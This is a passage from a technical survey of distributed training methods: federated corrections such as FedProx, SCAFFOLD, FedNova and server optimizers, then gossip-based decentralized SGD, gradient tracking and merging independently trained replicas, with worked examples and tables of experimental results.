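A stronger penalty brings the settling point closer to 9, but each round makes less progress. Like a smaller learning rate, FedProx reduces the bias without removing it. If the penalty is too weak, the training curve levels off early, as it does under plain averaging, and if it is too strong, the loss falls smoothly but very slowly. A strong penalty can also make local training unstable because it adds $\gamma$ to the curvature of each client's local objective. At a learning rate of 0.1 and $\gamma=12$, client 2 overshoots its target by more at every step and diverges.

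FedProx also lets slow devices return unfinished work. Li and colleagues report that, in their most heterogeneous settings, it improves test accuracy over Federated Averaging by 22 percentage points on average. Part of this gain comes from keeping the unfinished work rather than from the penalty. Their version of Federated Averaging discarded every device that did not finish in time, which was up to 90% of those chosen. Keeping the unfinished work made training faster and more stable even without the penalty ($\gamma=0$). Adding the penalty helped further, and some runs converged that had diverged without it. On IID data the penalty could slow training, so Li and colleagues suggest reducing it while the loss keeps falling. Their convergence guarantee is no better than the one for distributed SGD without local steps.

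### SCAFFOLD: subtracting each client's bias

Karimireddy and colleagues correct the direction of each local step instead of limiting how far the replica goes. In their algorithm, SCAFFOLD, client $i$ stores a vector $c_i$ that estimates its own gradient, and the server stores the average of these vectors, $c$. All of them, known as control variates, can start at zero. A round has five steps:

1. The server sends its model $x$ and the vector $c$ to the $S$ chosen clients.
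2. Each client copies $x$ into $y_i$ and takes $K$ steps of the form $y_i\leftarrow y_i-\eta\,(g_i(y_i)-c_i+c)$, where $g_i$ is its gradient on a batch.
3. Each client computes a new control variate, $c_i^+=c_i-c+\frac{1}{K\eta}(x-y_i)$.
4. Each client sends $y_i-x$ and $c_i^+-c_i$ to the server, and keeps $c_i^+$ for the next time it takes part.
5. The server moves $x$ by the average of the $y_i-x$, multiplied by a server learning rate, and adds $\frac1N\sum_i(c_i^+-c_i)$ to $c$.

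In step 2, subtracting $c_i$ removes the client's usual gradient, and adding $c$ replaces it with the average client's. By step 3, the replica has moved by $\eta$ times the sum of its corrected gradients, so $(x-y_i)/(K\eta)$ is their mean. Removing the correction leaves the mean of the raw gradients that the client computed.

At 9, the two clients' gradients are 9 and −9. Once $c_1=9$, $c_2=-9$ and $c=0$, both corrected gradients are zero and neither replica moves, whatever $K$ is, so 9 is the fixed point. The control variates need a few rounds to reach these values. If the model starts at 9 with all control variates at zero and $K=2$, the first round is the same as Federated Averaging and takes the model to 8.64. The clients now hold $c_1=8.55$ and $c_2=-4.95$, and the next four rounds give 8.76, 8.91, 8.98 and 9.01. Plain averaging would have continued down to 8.39.

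At the fixed point, the replicas stay together throughout the round, even though client 1's loss is 40.5 there and would be zero at its own minimum. The clients' disagreement now shows up only in the control variates, 9 and −9, so it can't be detected from the distance between replicas.

The correction is exact only at the point where the client estimated it. As the replica moves away from that point, the error grows in proportion to the difference between the client's curvature and the average curvature. For quadratic losses, Karimireddy and colleagues found that the best number of local steps is about the largest curvature divided by the largest such difference, which in the example is 9/4, or about two steps. Their theory limits the error by shrinking the local learning rate as $K$ grows. In another version of step 3, also from their paper, the client sets $c_i$ to its gradient at $x$.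 If the two clients use that version and train to completion, a model that starts at 8 goes to 10.8 and then to 5.8, with ever larger swings, and the loss jumps up and down between rounds.

For losses with curvature between $\mu$ and $H$, SCAFFOLD needs about

$$R\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu KS\,\epsilon}+\frac{H}{\mu}+\frac{N}{S}$$

rounds to bring the error down to $\epsilon$. Gradient dissimilarity, which slows Federated Averaging, does not appear. The last term, $N/S$, is the number of rounds in which the server could visit every client once. SCAFFOLD needs it because a client's correction is useful only if the client has taken part before.

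SCAFFOLD's main drawback is that clients must keep a vector as large as the model between rounds. Hospitals can do this, but a phone that joins once never uses the vector it stored. SCAFFOLD also doubles the communication. *Stochastic Controlled Averaging for Federated Learning with Communication Compression* (Huang, Li and Li, 2023) halves the upload with an equivalent formulation in which each client sends one model-sized vector. The client doesn't need to send a second vector because the change in $c_i$ equals $-c-(y_i-x)/(K\eta)$, which the server can compute from the change in the model.

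### FedNova: unequal amounts of local work

Averaging can itself introduce an error if clients take different numbers of local steps. Suppose that two clients have losses with curvature 1 and minima at 0 and 10. Client 1 has 100 examples and client 2 has 200, so the joint minimum is at 6.67. If each client makes one pass over its data in batches of 100, client 1 takes one step and client 2 takes two. With a small learning rate, client 2's update is about twice as long as it would be after one step, and the server also gives it twice the weight of client 1's. Client 2 therefore counts about four times as much as client 1 instead of twice, and the model settles close to 8.

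Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling the Objective Inconsistency Problem in Heterogeneous Federated Optimization*, proved that Federated Averaging generally minimizes the wrong objective in this way, and that a smaller learning rate does not help. Their remedy, FedNova, divides each client's change by its number of steps $K_i$ before averaging:

$$w_{t+1}=w_t-\bar K\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}\cdot\frac{w_t-w_{t+1}^i}{K_i},\qquad \bar K=\sum_i\frac{n_i}{n}K_i$$

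The factor $\bar K$ restores the length of the update. In the example, the settling point returns to 6.67 as the learning rate shrinks. For clients that use momentum or a FedProx penalty, the divisor is the total weight that their optimizer gives to the round's gradients. Wang and colleagues also showed that the FedProx penalty reduces this error only by slowing training. When $\eta\gamma=1$, the error disappears, but a round then makes no more progress than a single step.

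FedNova does not correct drift caused by curvature. If all clients take the same number of steps, it is identical to Federated Averaging, so in the example with curvatures 1 and 9 it still settles at 7.09.

Unequal participation also distorts the objective, and dividing by the number of steps doesn't correct this. Rahimi and Kalogerias (2026), in *FEDERAGE*, proved that if the server averages the updates it receives, it minimizes a loss that weights each client by how often it participates. In their example, three of five clients join a round with probability 0.3 and two with probability 0.05. The model fits the frequent clients and does worse on the rare ones, and an accuracy figure weighted toward frequent clients would hide this. The server usually doesn't have these probabilities, so it can't reweight the clients. Rahimi and Kalogerias have each client put extra weight on the batches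 with the highest loss, which tends to help clients that the model fits poorly.

### FedOpt: an optimizer at the server

DiLoCo's outer momentum belongs to a family of methods that Reddi, Charles and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Federated Optimization*, named FedOpt. The server passes the clients' average change, $\Delta$, to an ordinary optimizer. With Adam, the method that AdamW modifies, the server computes

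$$m\leftarrow\beta_1m+(1-\beta_1)\Delta,\qquad v\leftarrow\beta_2v+(1-\beta_2)\Delta^2,\qquad w\leftarrow w+\eta_s\frac{m}{\sqrt v+\kappa}$$

where $\Delta$ is the average of the clients' $w_{t+1}^i-w_t$, $\eta_s$ is the server's learning rate and $\kappa$ is a small constant. A parameter whose past changes were small has a small $v$ and so takes relatively large steps. The clients run plain SGD, keep nothing between rounds and send no more than in Federated Averaging. According to *FDA-Opt* (2025), clients are poor places to run Adam because they often have too little data for reliable statistics and cannot store the optimizer's state. If they run it anyway and synchronize their states, communication doubles, as *A Field Guide to Federated Optimization* (2021) notes.

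Training with a server optimizer settles at the same point as Federated Averaging, where the average change is zero. In the two-client example with five local steps, that point is 7.09 for any server optimizer.

A larger server learning rate can help indirectly by making small client learning rates practical. At a client learning rate of 0.01, where the settling point is 8.85, each round covers only 21% of the remaining distance. If the server multiplies the average change by four, a round covers 85% and the settling point doesn't move. Reddi and colleagues likewise conclude that choosing the two learning rates carefully reduces the effect of heterogeneity but can't remove it. They also found that the client learning rate has to decay for training to converge, since drift otherwise persists however small the server's steps become. A run with this problem improves quickly and then levels off.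 If lowering the client learning rate at that point makes the loss fall again, drift was probably part of the cause.

The error that FedNova corrects can also affect Adam. *Accelerating Fair Federated Learning* (2023) points out that averaging the clients' accumulated updates without normalizing them gives Adam a biased pseudo-gradient. The server can combine the two corrections by normalizing the updates first and then passing the average to Adam.

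### Which correction is worth having

SCAFFOLD did best in tests by its inventors, Karimireddy and colleagues. They divided a set of handwritten characters among 100 clients, with 20 taking part in each round, and counted the rounds a linear classifier needed to reach 50% accuracy. One pass over the local data took five steps. "Sorted" means they divided the images by label, and "10% shuffled" means a tenth of each client's images came from the common pool.

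| Method | Sorted, 1 pass | Sorted, 20 passes | 10% shuffled, 1 pass | 10% shuffled, 20 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCAFFOLD | 77 | 266 | 62 | 11 |
| Federated Averaging | 258 | over 1,000 | 74 | 18 |
| FedProx | over 1,000 | over 1,000 | 979 | 916 |

SGD with a single step per round needed 317 rounds on the sorted data and 365 on the partly shuffled data. SCAFFOLD needed fewer rounds in every setting, but extra local steps slowed it on sorted data, as expected if its corrections go out of date within a round. The test is weak evidence about FedProx, because the team fixed its penalty at 1 and noted that tuning might improve the results. On a small neural network, SCAFFOLD was modestly more accurate than plain averaging after 1,000 rounds, reaching 80.1% accuracy against 78.7% on sorted data and 84.2% against 82.8% on partly shuffled data.

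Wang and colleagues tested SCAFFOLD separately in their FedNova experiments. They trained a larger image network for 100 rounds on CIFAR-10, divided among 16 clients with a strong skew ($\alpha=0.1$). Each client made a random two to five passes over its data, or between 16 and 1,020 steps. Federated Averaging reached 64.2% accuracy, FedProx 63.7% and SCAFFOLD 74.7%. FedNova reached 73.2% with no stored state and half of SCAFFOLD's communication, so dividing each update by its number of steps was enough to get most of SCAFFOLD's gain. In a related simulation with quadratic losses and 30 clients, a close relative of SCAFFOLD diverged when the number of local steps varied at random.

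Reddi and colleagues ran the broadest comparison, with seven tasks and learning rates tuned separately for each method. Most tasks had 10 clients per round, and three of the five datasets were already divided by user. The table gives validation accuracy in percent for six tasks, except in the last row, which shows how many of the correct tags were among the model's top five guesses.

| Task | Federated Averaging | Server momentum | Server Adam |
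|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, 10 classes | 72.8 | 77.4 | 77.4 |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 44.7 | 52.4 | 52.5 |
| Handwritten characters | 84.9 | 85.2 | 85.6 |
| Shakespeare, next character | 56.9 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| Stack Overflow, next word | 19.5 | 23.8 | 25.2 |
| Stack Overflow, tags | 30.0 | 36.9 | 65.8 |

The server optimizer made almost no difference on the handwriting and Shakespeare data, which are naturally divided. The largest gains were on Stack Overflow, and the team attributes them to rare words rather than drift. Most words are rare, so most clients send a change near zero for the parameters tied to a given word. Unlike plain averaging, Adam takes large steps on those parameters when a change does arrive.

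SCAFFOLD did no better than Federated Averaging on any of the tasks, and on several it did worse. The result carries extra weight because Reddi also co-wrote the SCAFFOLD paper. On Stack Overflow the two methods performed almost identically. The dataset has 342,477 clients, and even the larger of the two runs sampled clients only 75,000 times (50 in each of 1,500 rounds), so few clients ever used their stored control variates. On the other tasks clients did return, but usually after many rounds, when their corrections were stale. Reddi and colleagues add that methods of this type often speed up training only near the end, and phones rarely train for that long.

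In 2022, Wang and colleagues, who introduced average drift at optimum, concluded from earlier experiments that SCAFFOLD and Federated Averaging perform about equally on many realistic federated datasets. If average drift at the optimum is close to zero on such data, SCAFFOLD has little bias to remove. Together, the tests support using SCAFFOLD when a few institutions with strongly skewed data take part often, but they give little reason to use it on phones.

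In deep networks it may be better to correct only part of the model. Li and colleagues, who defined drift diversity, argue that SCAFFOLD's technique gives little or no speedup when applied to a whole deep network. They found the most drift in the final layers, so their method, FedPVR, uses control variates there and plain SGD everywhere else. The control variates add at most a tenth of the model's size to the communication. On two image datasets and two networks, FedPVR reached a given accuracy in fewer rounds than Federated Averaging, FedProx or SCAFFOLD. Correcting the classifier also made the earlier layers differ more between clients, without reducing final accuracy. The team suggests that the correction gives clients more freedom to learn varied features.

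Proposals from 2025 and 2026 mostly extend these methods. *FedAdaVR* (2026) combines control variates with server optimizers for federations with few participating clients. Najafi, Tavassolipour and Shariatpanahi (2026), in *Joint Domain-Class Modeling for Federated Learning under Feature Skew*, extend Federated Averaging and SCAFFOLD for clients whose pictures of the same things look different. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Learning with Sample-level Client Drift Mitigation*, trace drift to individual examples. They found that examples with a high loss under the shared model move a replica furthest, so their clients train on low-loss examples first and add the others gradually. That could leave less training time for information that only one client has. Each team reports that its method improves on the older ones, but this is weak evidence about how the older ones rank against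 each other.

### Starting from a pretrained model

Most of these comparisons started from random parameters, but in practice a server can often train a model on public data first. *Where to Begin?* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared 15 combinations of client and server methods on four datasets, starting from either random or pretrained parameters and tuning the learning rates separately for each starting point.

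Pretraining raised accuracy by up to 40% and narrowed the gap between IID and non-IID data. Methods designed for heterogeneity usually helped when training started from random parameters. With pretraining, the methods performed similarly, and using Adam at the server mattered more than any correction for heterogeneity. In one test, 30% of the clients in each round made between one and five passes over their data while the rest made one. FedNova beat plain averaging from a random start, but with pretraining, Adam at the server with plain SGD at the clients beat FedNova, FedProx and a third correction method.

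It is less clear why a better start should reduce drift. In the two-client example the starting point makes no difference, because Federated Averaging reaches the same settling point from anywhere. The pretrained models did not always start with a lower loss, but their loss had lower curvature. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian was 662 for the pretrained model and 4,843 for the randomly initialized one on CIFAR-10, 26 and 356 on handwritten characters, and only 151 and 185 on Stack Overflow. Under Patel's learning-rate threshold of $1/(HK)$, a smaller $H$ leaves room for more local steps. This is consistent with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that, with pretraining, more passes over the local data no longer reduced the final accuracy on CIFAR-10. The clients' updates were also better aligned than from a random start, where they were almost at right angles to one another.

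In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, pretraining did not prevent the damage, possibly because the skew was more extreme. Nguyen and colleagues' most skewed clients had a few dominant classes, while a client with a single class can lower its loss by predicting that class for every image, however good its features are.

Freezing most of the pretrained model would limit how far the replicas could drift, but it can reduce accuracy. When the team trained only the last layer, accuracy was close to that of full training on Stack Overflow but much lower on CIFAR-10. They recommend Adam at the server and SGD at the clients when a pretrained model is available. They also warn that public data may not represent all users, so pretraining on it can introduce the same bias into every replica.

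## Reconciling replicas without a central server

SCAFFOLD, FedNova and the other corrections described so far need a server that combines the replicas and sends one model back. Without a server, each replica can only average its parameters with those of its neighbors. Researchers call this gossip averaging because a replica's updates reach distant replicas only through those in between.

### Mixing on a ring

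Let $x_i$ be the parameters of replica $i$. One mixing step is

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_{j=1}^{N} w_{ij}\,x_j$$

The weights $w_{ij}$ form the mixing matrix $W$, where $w_{ij}$ is zero if replicas $i$ and $j$ have no link. Each weight is the same in both directions and each replica's weights add up to 1, so mixing keeps the average of all replicas constant.

Take four replicas in a ring, each with one parameter. Each keeps half of its own value and takes a quarter from each neighbor:

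$$W=\frac14\begin{pmatrix}2&1&0&1\\1&2&1&0\\0&1&2&1\\1&0&1&2\end{pmatrix}$$

Suppose four replicas in a ring each hold one number, and in each round every replica replaces its number with half its own value plus a quarter of each neighbor's. Starting from (4, 0, 0, 0), the values become (2, 1, 0, 1), then (1.5, 1, 0.5, 1), then (1.25, 1, 0.75, 1). The average stays at 1, and after the first round each value's distance from the average halves every round.

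The differences from the average at the start are 3, −1, −1, −1. They are the sum of two patterns: 1, −1, 1, −1, which alternates around the ring, and 2, 0, −2, 0, which separates opposite replicas. Mixing wipes out the alternating pattern at once and halves the other. These factors, 0 and ½, are eigenvalues of $W$. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_1=1$, belongs to full agreement, which mixing leaves unchanged. The spectral gap measures how fast the most stubborn disagreement shrinks:

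$$\delta = 1-\max\{|\lambda_2|,|\lambda_N|\}$$

Here $\lambda_2$ is the second-largest eigenvalue and $\lambda_N$ the smallest. The gap is ½ for this ring, 1 if every node averages with every other node, and 0 for a network split into two unconnected parts. Many papers instead use $p=2\delta-\delta^2$, the minimum share of the squared disagreement that one mixing step removes. For this ring, $p$ is ¾.

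The usual measure of disagreement is the consensus distance,

$$\Xi=\sqrt{\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\|x_i-\bar x\|^2}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average of the replicas. In the example it falls from 1.73 to 0.71 and then 0.35. Mixing alone would take it to zero.

### Why training keeps replicas apart

Decentralized SGD adds a gradient step before each mixing:

$$x_i \leftarrow \sum_j w_{ij}\bigl(x_j-\eta\nabla F_j(x_j)\bigr)$$

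Suppose the four replicas have losses of curvature 1 with minima at 4, 0, 0 and 0, so their average loss is minimized at 1. With a learning rate of 0.1, they settle at 1.18, 1, 0.82 and 1. The next gradient step moves the first replica to 1.46 and its neighbors to 0.9, and mixing returns the first replica to 1.18. Each mixing step halves the disagreement between opposite replicas, but each gradient step restores it, so the consensus distance stays at 0.13. A learning rate of 0.05 roughly halves this distance. The replicas agree fully only in the limit as the learning rate goes to zero.

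The average of the four is exactly 1 because their curvatures are equal. For the earlier pair of clients with curvatures 1 and 9, Federated Averaging with one step per round reaches the joint minimum at 9. If each client instead keeps three quarters of its own value and takes a quarter of the other's after every step, they settle at 7.63 and 9.15. Their average is 8.39, which Federated Averaging also reaches with two local steps. Incomplete mixing therefore causes client drift even when replicas communicate after every step. In *A Unified Theory of Decentralized SGD with Changing Topology and Local Updates*, Koloskova, Loizou and colleagues (2020) found that their guarantee depends only on $p/K$, so taking $K$ local steps between mixings affects it in the same way as dividing $p$ by $K$.

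The average of the replicas can also perform much better than the individual replicas. *On the Surprising Effectiveness of a Single Global Merging in Decentralized Learning* (2025) found that replicas trained with sparse gossip did nearly as badly on global test data as replicas that never communicated, but averaging them all once at the end gave a large gain. Without that final merge, users get the individual replicas rather than the average.

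### Results for decentralized SGD

Decentralized training became attractive because of its speed. With a central server, the busiest machine handles as many models per step as there are replicas, while on a ring each machine exchanges models with two neighbors. In *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?*, Lian, Zhang and colleagues (2017) proved that, after enough steps, decentralized training with $N$ replicas needs about $1/N$ as many steps as training with one, just as centralized training does. On slow networks their method ran up to ten times as fast as centralized versions. In a test with an image network on gigabit links, one machine needed about 80 passes over the data to reach a given training loss, and 16 machines needed 5.

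"Enough steps" can be a great many. In Lian and colleagues' guarantee for a ring, doubling the number of replicas multiplies the required steps by $2^9=512$ if all replicas draw on the same data, and by $2^{13}=8{,}192$ if each has its own share. Their experiments did far better than this. Koloskova and colleagues gave a tighter estimate for bowl-shaped losses with curvature between $\mu$ and $H$. To bring the error down to $\epsilon$, decentralized SGD needs about

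$$T\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{\mu N\epsilon}+\frac{\sqrt H\,(\zeta+\sqrt p\,\sigma)}{\mu\, p\,\sqrt\epsilon}+\frac{H}{\mu p}$$

steps, up to constants and logarithms, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the gradient noise and $\zeta$ is the gradient dissimilarity at the joint optimum. The network does not appear in the first term, so it matters little when gradients are noisy and the target error is small. In their simulations with 25 replicas and strong noise, neither the layout nor the heterogeneity changed the number of steps. With exact gradients, both did.

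Heterogeneity is divided by $p$, so differences between the replicas' data do more harm when the replicas are poorly connected. Koloskova and colleagues proved that no better analysis can remove the $\zeta$ term, even if all losses have curvature 1 and gradients are exact. This is because, as in the four-replica ring, a lower error requires a smaller learning rate, which requires more steps.

### How much disagreement training tolerates

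Replicas don't have to agree perfectly to train as well as a centralized model. Kong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Consensus Control for Decentralized Deep Learning*, proved that decentralized SGD keeps the centralized rate as long as

$$\Xi^2\le\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{HN}+\frac{\|\nabla F(\bar x)\|^2}{8H^2}$$

The right-hand side is called the critical consensus distance. Without noise, the condition lets disagreement change the replicas' gradients by up to about a third of the length of the average gradient. Unlike this limit, the actual distance depends on the network, and it grows as the learning rate rises or $p$ shrinks.

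$H$ and $\sigma$ are unknown for a neural network, so Kong and colleagues looked for the threshold by experiment. They trained an image network on shuffled CIFAR-10 data, with the replicas connected in a ring. Exact averaging gave about 92.8% accuracy with any number of replicas, while the ring gave 92.4% with 16 replicas, 91.8% with 32 and 89.6% with 64. They then controlled the consensus distance in one phase of training at a time by mixing several times per step, and used exact averaging in the other phases.

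Disagreement did the most harm in the first phase, before the learning rate first dropped. With 32 replicas, accuracy was 91.8% when disagreement in that phase was uncontrolled, 92.4% when it was halved, and 92.7% when it was cut to a quarter. Cutting it further brought no gain, and training for longer did not make up for a poor first phase. In the second phase, uncontrolled disagreement gave slightly higher accuracy than exact averaging (93.0% against 92.8%), possibly because it acts as useful noise. Cutting disagreement to a quarter of its usual level was also enough for a small translation model.

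The experiments above all used shuffled data, where replicas disagree mostly because of noise. Ghaderyan and Werner (2026), in *DPA*, trained the same kind of network on a ring of 16 replicas with skewed labels. Plain decentralized SGD reached 57.5% accuracy at $\alpha=0.1$ and 30.3% at $\alpha=0.01$, the most extreme skew.

### Gradient tracking

Gradient tracking removes the effect of heterogeneity by giving each replica a running estimate of everyone's average gradient. Replica $i$ stores this estimate, the tracker $y_i$, alongside its parameters. Koloskova, Lin and Stich (2022), in *An Improved Analysis of Gradient Tracking for Decentralized Machine Learning*, describe the method as follows. Each tracker starts as the replica's own gradient, and then at every step the replica does four things:

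1. It exchanges parameters and trackers with its neighbors.
2. It updates its parameters with the trackers in place of gradients: $x_i\leftarrow\sum_j w_{ij}(x_j-\eta y_j)$.
3. It computes its gradient $g_i^{\text{new}}$ at the new parameters.
4. It mixes the trackers and adds the change in its own gradient: $y_i\leftarrow\sum_j w_{ij}y_j+g_i^{\text{new}}-g_i^{\text{old}}$.

Mixing doesn't change the average of the trackers, and step 4 adds exactly the change in the gradients, so the average tracker always equals the average of the replicas' current gradients. If training settles and the gradients stop changing, mixing makes every tracker equal to that average. The replicas can then stop moving only if the average gradient is zero and they all agree, since mixing moves replicas that differ. They therefore all sit at the joint minimum, which is 1 in the ring example and 9 for the pair with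 unequal curvatures. At 9 the two clients' own gradients are still 9 and −9, but both trackers are zero.

*Beyond Scaffold* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) analyzes SCAFFOLD as a form of gradient tracking. The server supplies the average gradient in federated learning, while in decentralized learning it spreads between nodes by gossip.

Tracking removes $\zeta$ from the estimate of $T$, but it doubles the communication, and gradient noise still pushes replicas apart on poorly connected networks. *Pareto-optimal Trade-offs Between Communication and Computation with Flexible Gradient Tracking* (2025) describes tracking as more sensitive to the network than decentralized SGD, whereas Koloskova, Lin and Stich proved that the two are about equally sensitive on many practical networks, provided that each replica gives enough weight to its own value.

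Ghaderyan and Werner's comparison shows how much tracking helps a real network on skewed data. The figures are the 16 replicas' average test accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent.

| Method | Model-sized vectors sent to each neighbor per step | $\alpha=0.1$ | $\alpha=0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decentralized SGD | 1 | 57.5 | 30.3 |
| Gradient tracking | 2 | 70.3 | 58.3 |
| QG-GUTm | 1 | 85.2 | 65.9 |
| DPA-1G | 1 | 86.1 | 78.5 |
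| DPA | 2 | 86.7 | 82.0 |

The last three methods use momentum, which standard gradient tracking lacks. Each replica computes a shared direction from how its own parameters changed after mixing, so it doesn't have to send momentum to other replicas. DPA also keeps and mixes a smoothed copy of the model, but DPA-1G does so less often. Ghaderyan and Werner tuned their own methods but took the settings for decentralized SGD and QG-GUTm from an earlier benchmark, which may exaggerate DPA's lead.

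### A test on language models

*Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (Hewa Koneputugodage, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) applies gossip to DiLoCo, in which replicas train independently for many steps and then pause while the system averages their pseudo-gradients. The paper splits this synchronization into two parts. One averages the parameters in the background during the next round of local training, and the other averages the newest pseudo-gradients while training pauses. Each replica starts the next round from its own up-to-date parameters, which differ from those of the other replicas.

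Either mixing can include all replicas, or it can use random pairs, in which each replica averages with one partner. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are the shares of squared disagreement that the background and waiting mixings leave in place, the bound on the squared distance between replicas is proportional to

$$1+\frac{\rho_2}{1-\rho_1}$$

This is at most 2 when background mixing averages all replicas ($\rho_1=0$), even with no second mixing. It is unbounded when there is no background mixing ($\rho_1=1$) and the second mixing is not exact averaging.

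The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on web text with eight replicas and 100 local steps. The table shows results after 10 billion tokens. The computing time comes from a simulation of links at 200 megabits per second.

| Background mixing | Mixing while chips wait | Perplexity | Time spent computing | Largest parameter distance | Largest output distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | All replicas (DiLoCo) | 18.65 | 53% | 65.5 | 0.21 |
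| All replicas | Random pairs | 18.80 | 66% | 106.5 | 0.22 |
| Random pairs | Random pairs | 19.37 | 66% | 234.8 | 0.24 |
| All replicas | None | 19.42 | 100% | 145.1 | 0.34 |

Data-parallel training reached a perplexity of 17.53 but would have spent only 1% of its time computing. Training on a trillion tokens would take about 16 weeks without any waiting, against 29 for DiLoCo. Gossip also handles link failures better. A failed link forces averaging over all replicas to restart, whereas a missed exchange between two replicas only weakens the mixing. However, the perplexity penalty grows with the number of replicas. With 16 replicas and the same total batch, perplexity rose to 19.99 for DiLoCo and 22.24 for random pairs alone.

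Output distance compares the next-word probabilities of each replica with those of the averaged model on one held-out batch of text. It did not track parameter distance. Replicas that used only random pairs were the furthest apart in parameters, but their predictions were almost as similar as those of DiLoCo's replicas. Training diverged when it used the overlap technique of an older method, Streaming DiLoCo, without that method's other components. The parameter distance was only about 22 at that point, too low to reveal the problem, but the output distance had jumped to about 3, roughly ten times its peak in stable runs.

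These replicas were all trained on one web corpus, and the bound has no term for differences in data. The experiment is therefore evidence that language models tolerate inexact averaging, but not that gossip can reconcile replicas trained on conflicting data.

### Choosing a network layout

The spectral gap determines how many mixings a layout needs. The table gives the number of mixings after which any disagreement between replicas has at least halved. Each link has weight $1/(d+1)$, where $d$ is the number of neighbors at whichever end has more, and each replica gives the remaining weight to its own model. For random pairs, the two partners average their models equally, and the number in the table holds on average.

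| Layout | Partners per mixing, 16 replicas | Mixings to halve, 16 replicas | Mixings to halve, 64 replicas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 2 | 14 | 216 |
| Square grid with opposite edges joined | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Two fully connected groups, one link between them | 7 or 8 | 31 | 388 |
| New random pairs each time | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Everyone with everyone | 15 | 1 | 1 |

The number of links doesn't reliably predict how many mixings a network needs. The two dense groups have far more links than the ring, yet they need about twice as many mixings because all information exchanged between the groups must pass through a single connection. An engineer joining two data centers would gain more from a second link between them than from better links inside each. Long-range links help for the same reason. In their 16-machine test, Lian and colleagues found that training converged better when they connected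 each machine to the one farthest from it on the ring.

Averaging in random pairs takes little communication and spreads information quickly, but any replica must be able to reach any other. Kong and colleagues recommend random pairs and the exponential graph, in which each replica connects to those 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on places away. If 16 replicas average in turn with partners 1, 2, 4 and 8 places away, they agree exactly after four exchanges.

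When the communication network is fixed, replicas can mix several times per step. After $k$ mixings, at most $(1-p)^k$ of the squared disagreement remains, but a ring of 64 replicas would need hundreds of exchanges to approximate exact averaging. Kong and colleagues' results suggest mixing more early in training and less later. With 32 replicas on a ring, holding disagreement to a quarter of its usual level only in the first phase of training matched the 92.8% accuracy of exact averaging.

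Measuring the consensus distance $\Xi$ normally requires the average of all replicas, which gossip avoids computing. Kong and colleagues estimate it by having each replica measure how far one mixing step moves its parameters. The replicas then average the squares of these distances, which requires sending very little data. The square root $\Theta$ of that average bounds the consensus distance by $\Xi\le 2\Theta/p$. On a badly connected network $p$ is small, so replicas may barely move when they mix and still be far from those on the other side of the network.

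## Merging replicas that have been apart for a long time

Gossip and Federated Averaging repeatedly let replicas drift for a while and then average them. Some replicas go much longer without contact. For example, two hospitals may each fine-tune the same public model for months before they agree to combine the results, when it is too late to synchronize more often. A single merge at the end can still work, but its success depends less on the distance between the replicas' weights than on how each network arranges what it has learned.

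### The same function in different weights

Take a network with one input, two hidden units and one output. Each hidden unit multiplies the input by its incoming weight and passes on the result if it is positive, or 0 otherwise. The output is the sum of the hidden values, each multiplied by its outgoing weight. With the weights of network A below, the network computes $f(x)=x$ for every input. For example, an input of −3 gives hidden values 0 and 3, and the output is −3.

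| | Incoming weights | Outgoing weights | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 1, −1 | 1, −1 | $x$ |
| Network B (A with its units swapped) | −1, 1 | −1, 1 | $x$ |
| Average of A and B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Networks A and B both perform perfectly, but averaging them produces a useless network because each unit in A has the opposite weights to the unit in the same position in B, and the weights cancel.

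This freedom to reorder units is called permutation symmetry. If $P$ is a matrix that reorders the units of layer $\ell$, the changes

$$W_\ell' = P\,W_\ell,\qquad b_\ell' = P\,b_\ell,\qquad W_{\ell+1}' = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

to the layer's incoming weights, its constants and the next layer's weights leave the function as it was. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, count about $10^{3498}$ such arrangements for a network with three layers of 512 units. Two training runs from different random parameters will almost certainly end in different ones, which is a likely reason why McMahan and colleagues' digit networks could not be averaged without a common start.

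### Loss barriers and the shared start

To find out whether two models can be averaged, one can walk along the straight line between them and measure the loss on the way. The loss barrier is the highest point of that walk, compared with the mean of the two ends:

$$\max_{0\le t\le 1} F\bigl((1-t)\,w_A+t\,w_B\bigr)-\tfrac12\bigl(F(w_A)+F(w_B)\bigr)$$

For the two small networks, the model at position $t$ outputs $(1-2t)^2x$, which is correct at both ends and worst in the middle. Two models with no barrier between them are linearly connected, and any weighted average of them performs about as well as they do.

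In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) tested how much training two copies of a network must share to have no error barrier between them. They trained an image network for some number of steps, made two copies, and finished training each copy on the same data in a different random order. They measured the error at 30 points on the line between the copies and counted a rise of less than two percentage points as no barrier.

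Only the smallest network, trained on handwritten digits, passed when the copies separated at the start. For the others, the error between the copies rose to the level of random guessing. These networks passed when the copies first shared a short period of training, which was 1.5% and 3% of the total for two CIFAR-10 networks, and 16% and 20% for two networks trained on ImageNet, a much larger photograph collection.

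Copies that separate later also spend less time apart, which could have explained the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore repeated the CIFAR-10 tests, training every copy for the full number of steps after separation, and found the same barriers. So replicas that see the same data can still be merged after a long separation, as long as early training settled which arrangement they share before they separated.

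Fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model share that history, so most merging methods start from them. This doesn't guarantee that the models are linearly connected, and Ainsworth and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuned models were not.

### Aligning the units first

Without a shared start, one can try to undo the reordering. In the example, swapping B's units back turns it into A, and the average is then perfect. Ainsworth and colleagues tried three ways of finding the right order for real networks:

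- Match activations. Run the same inputs through both networks and pair the units that respond most alike.
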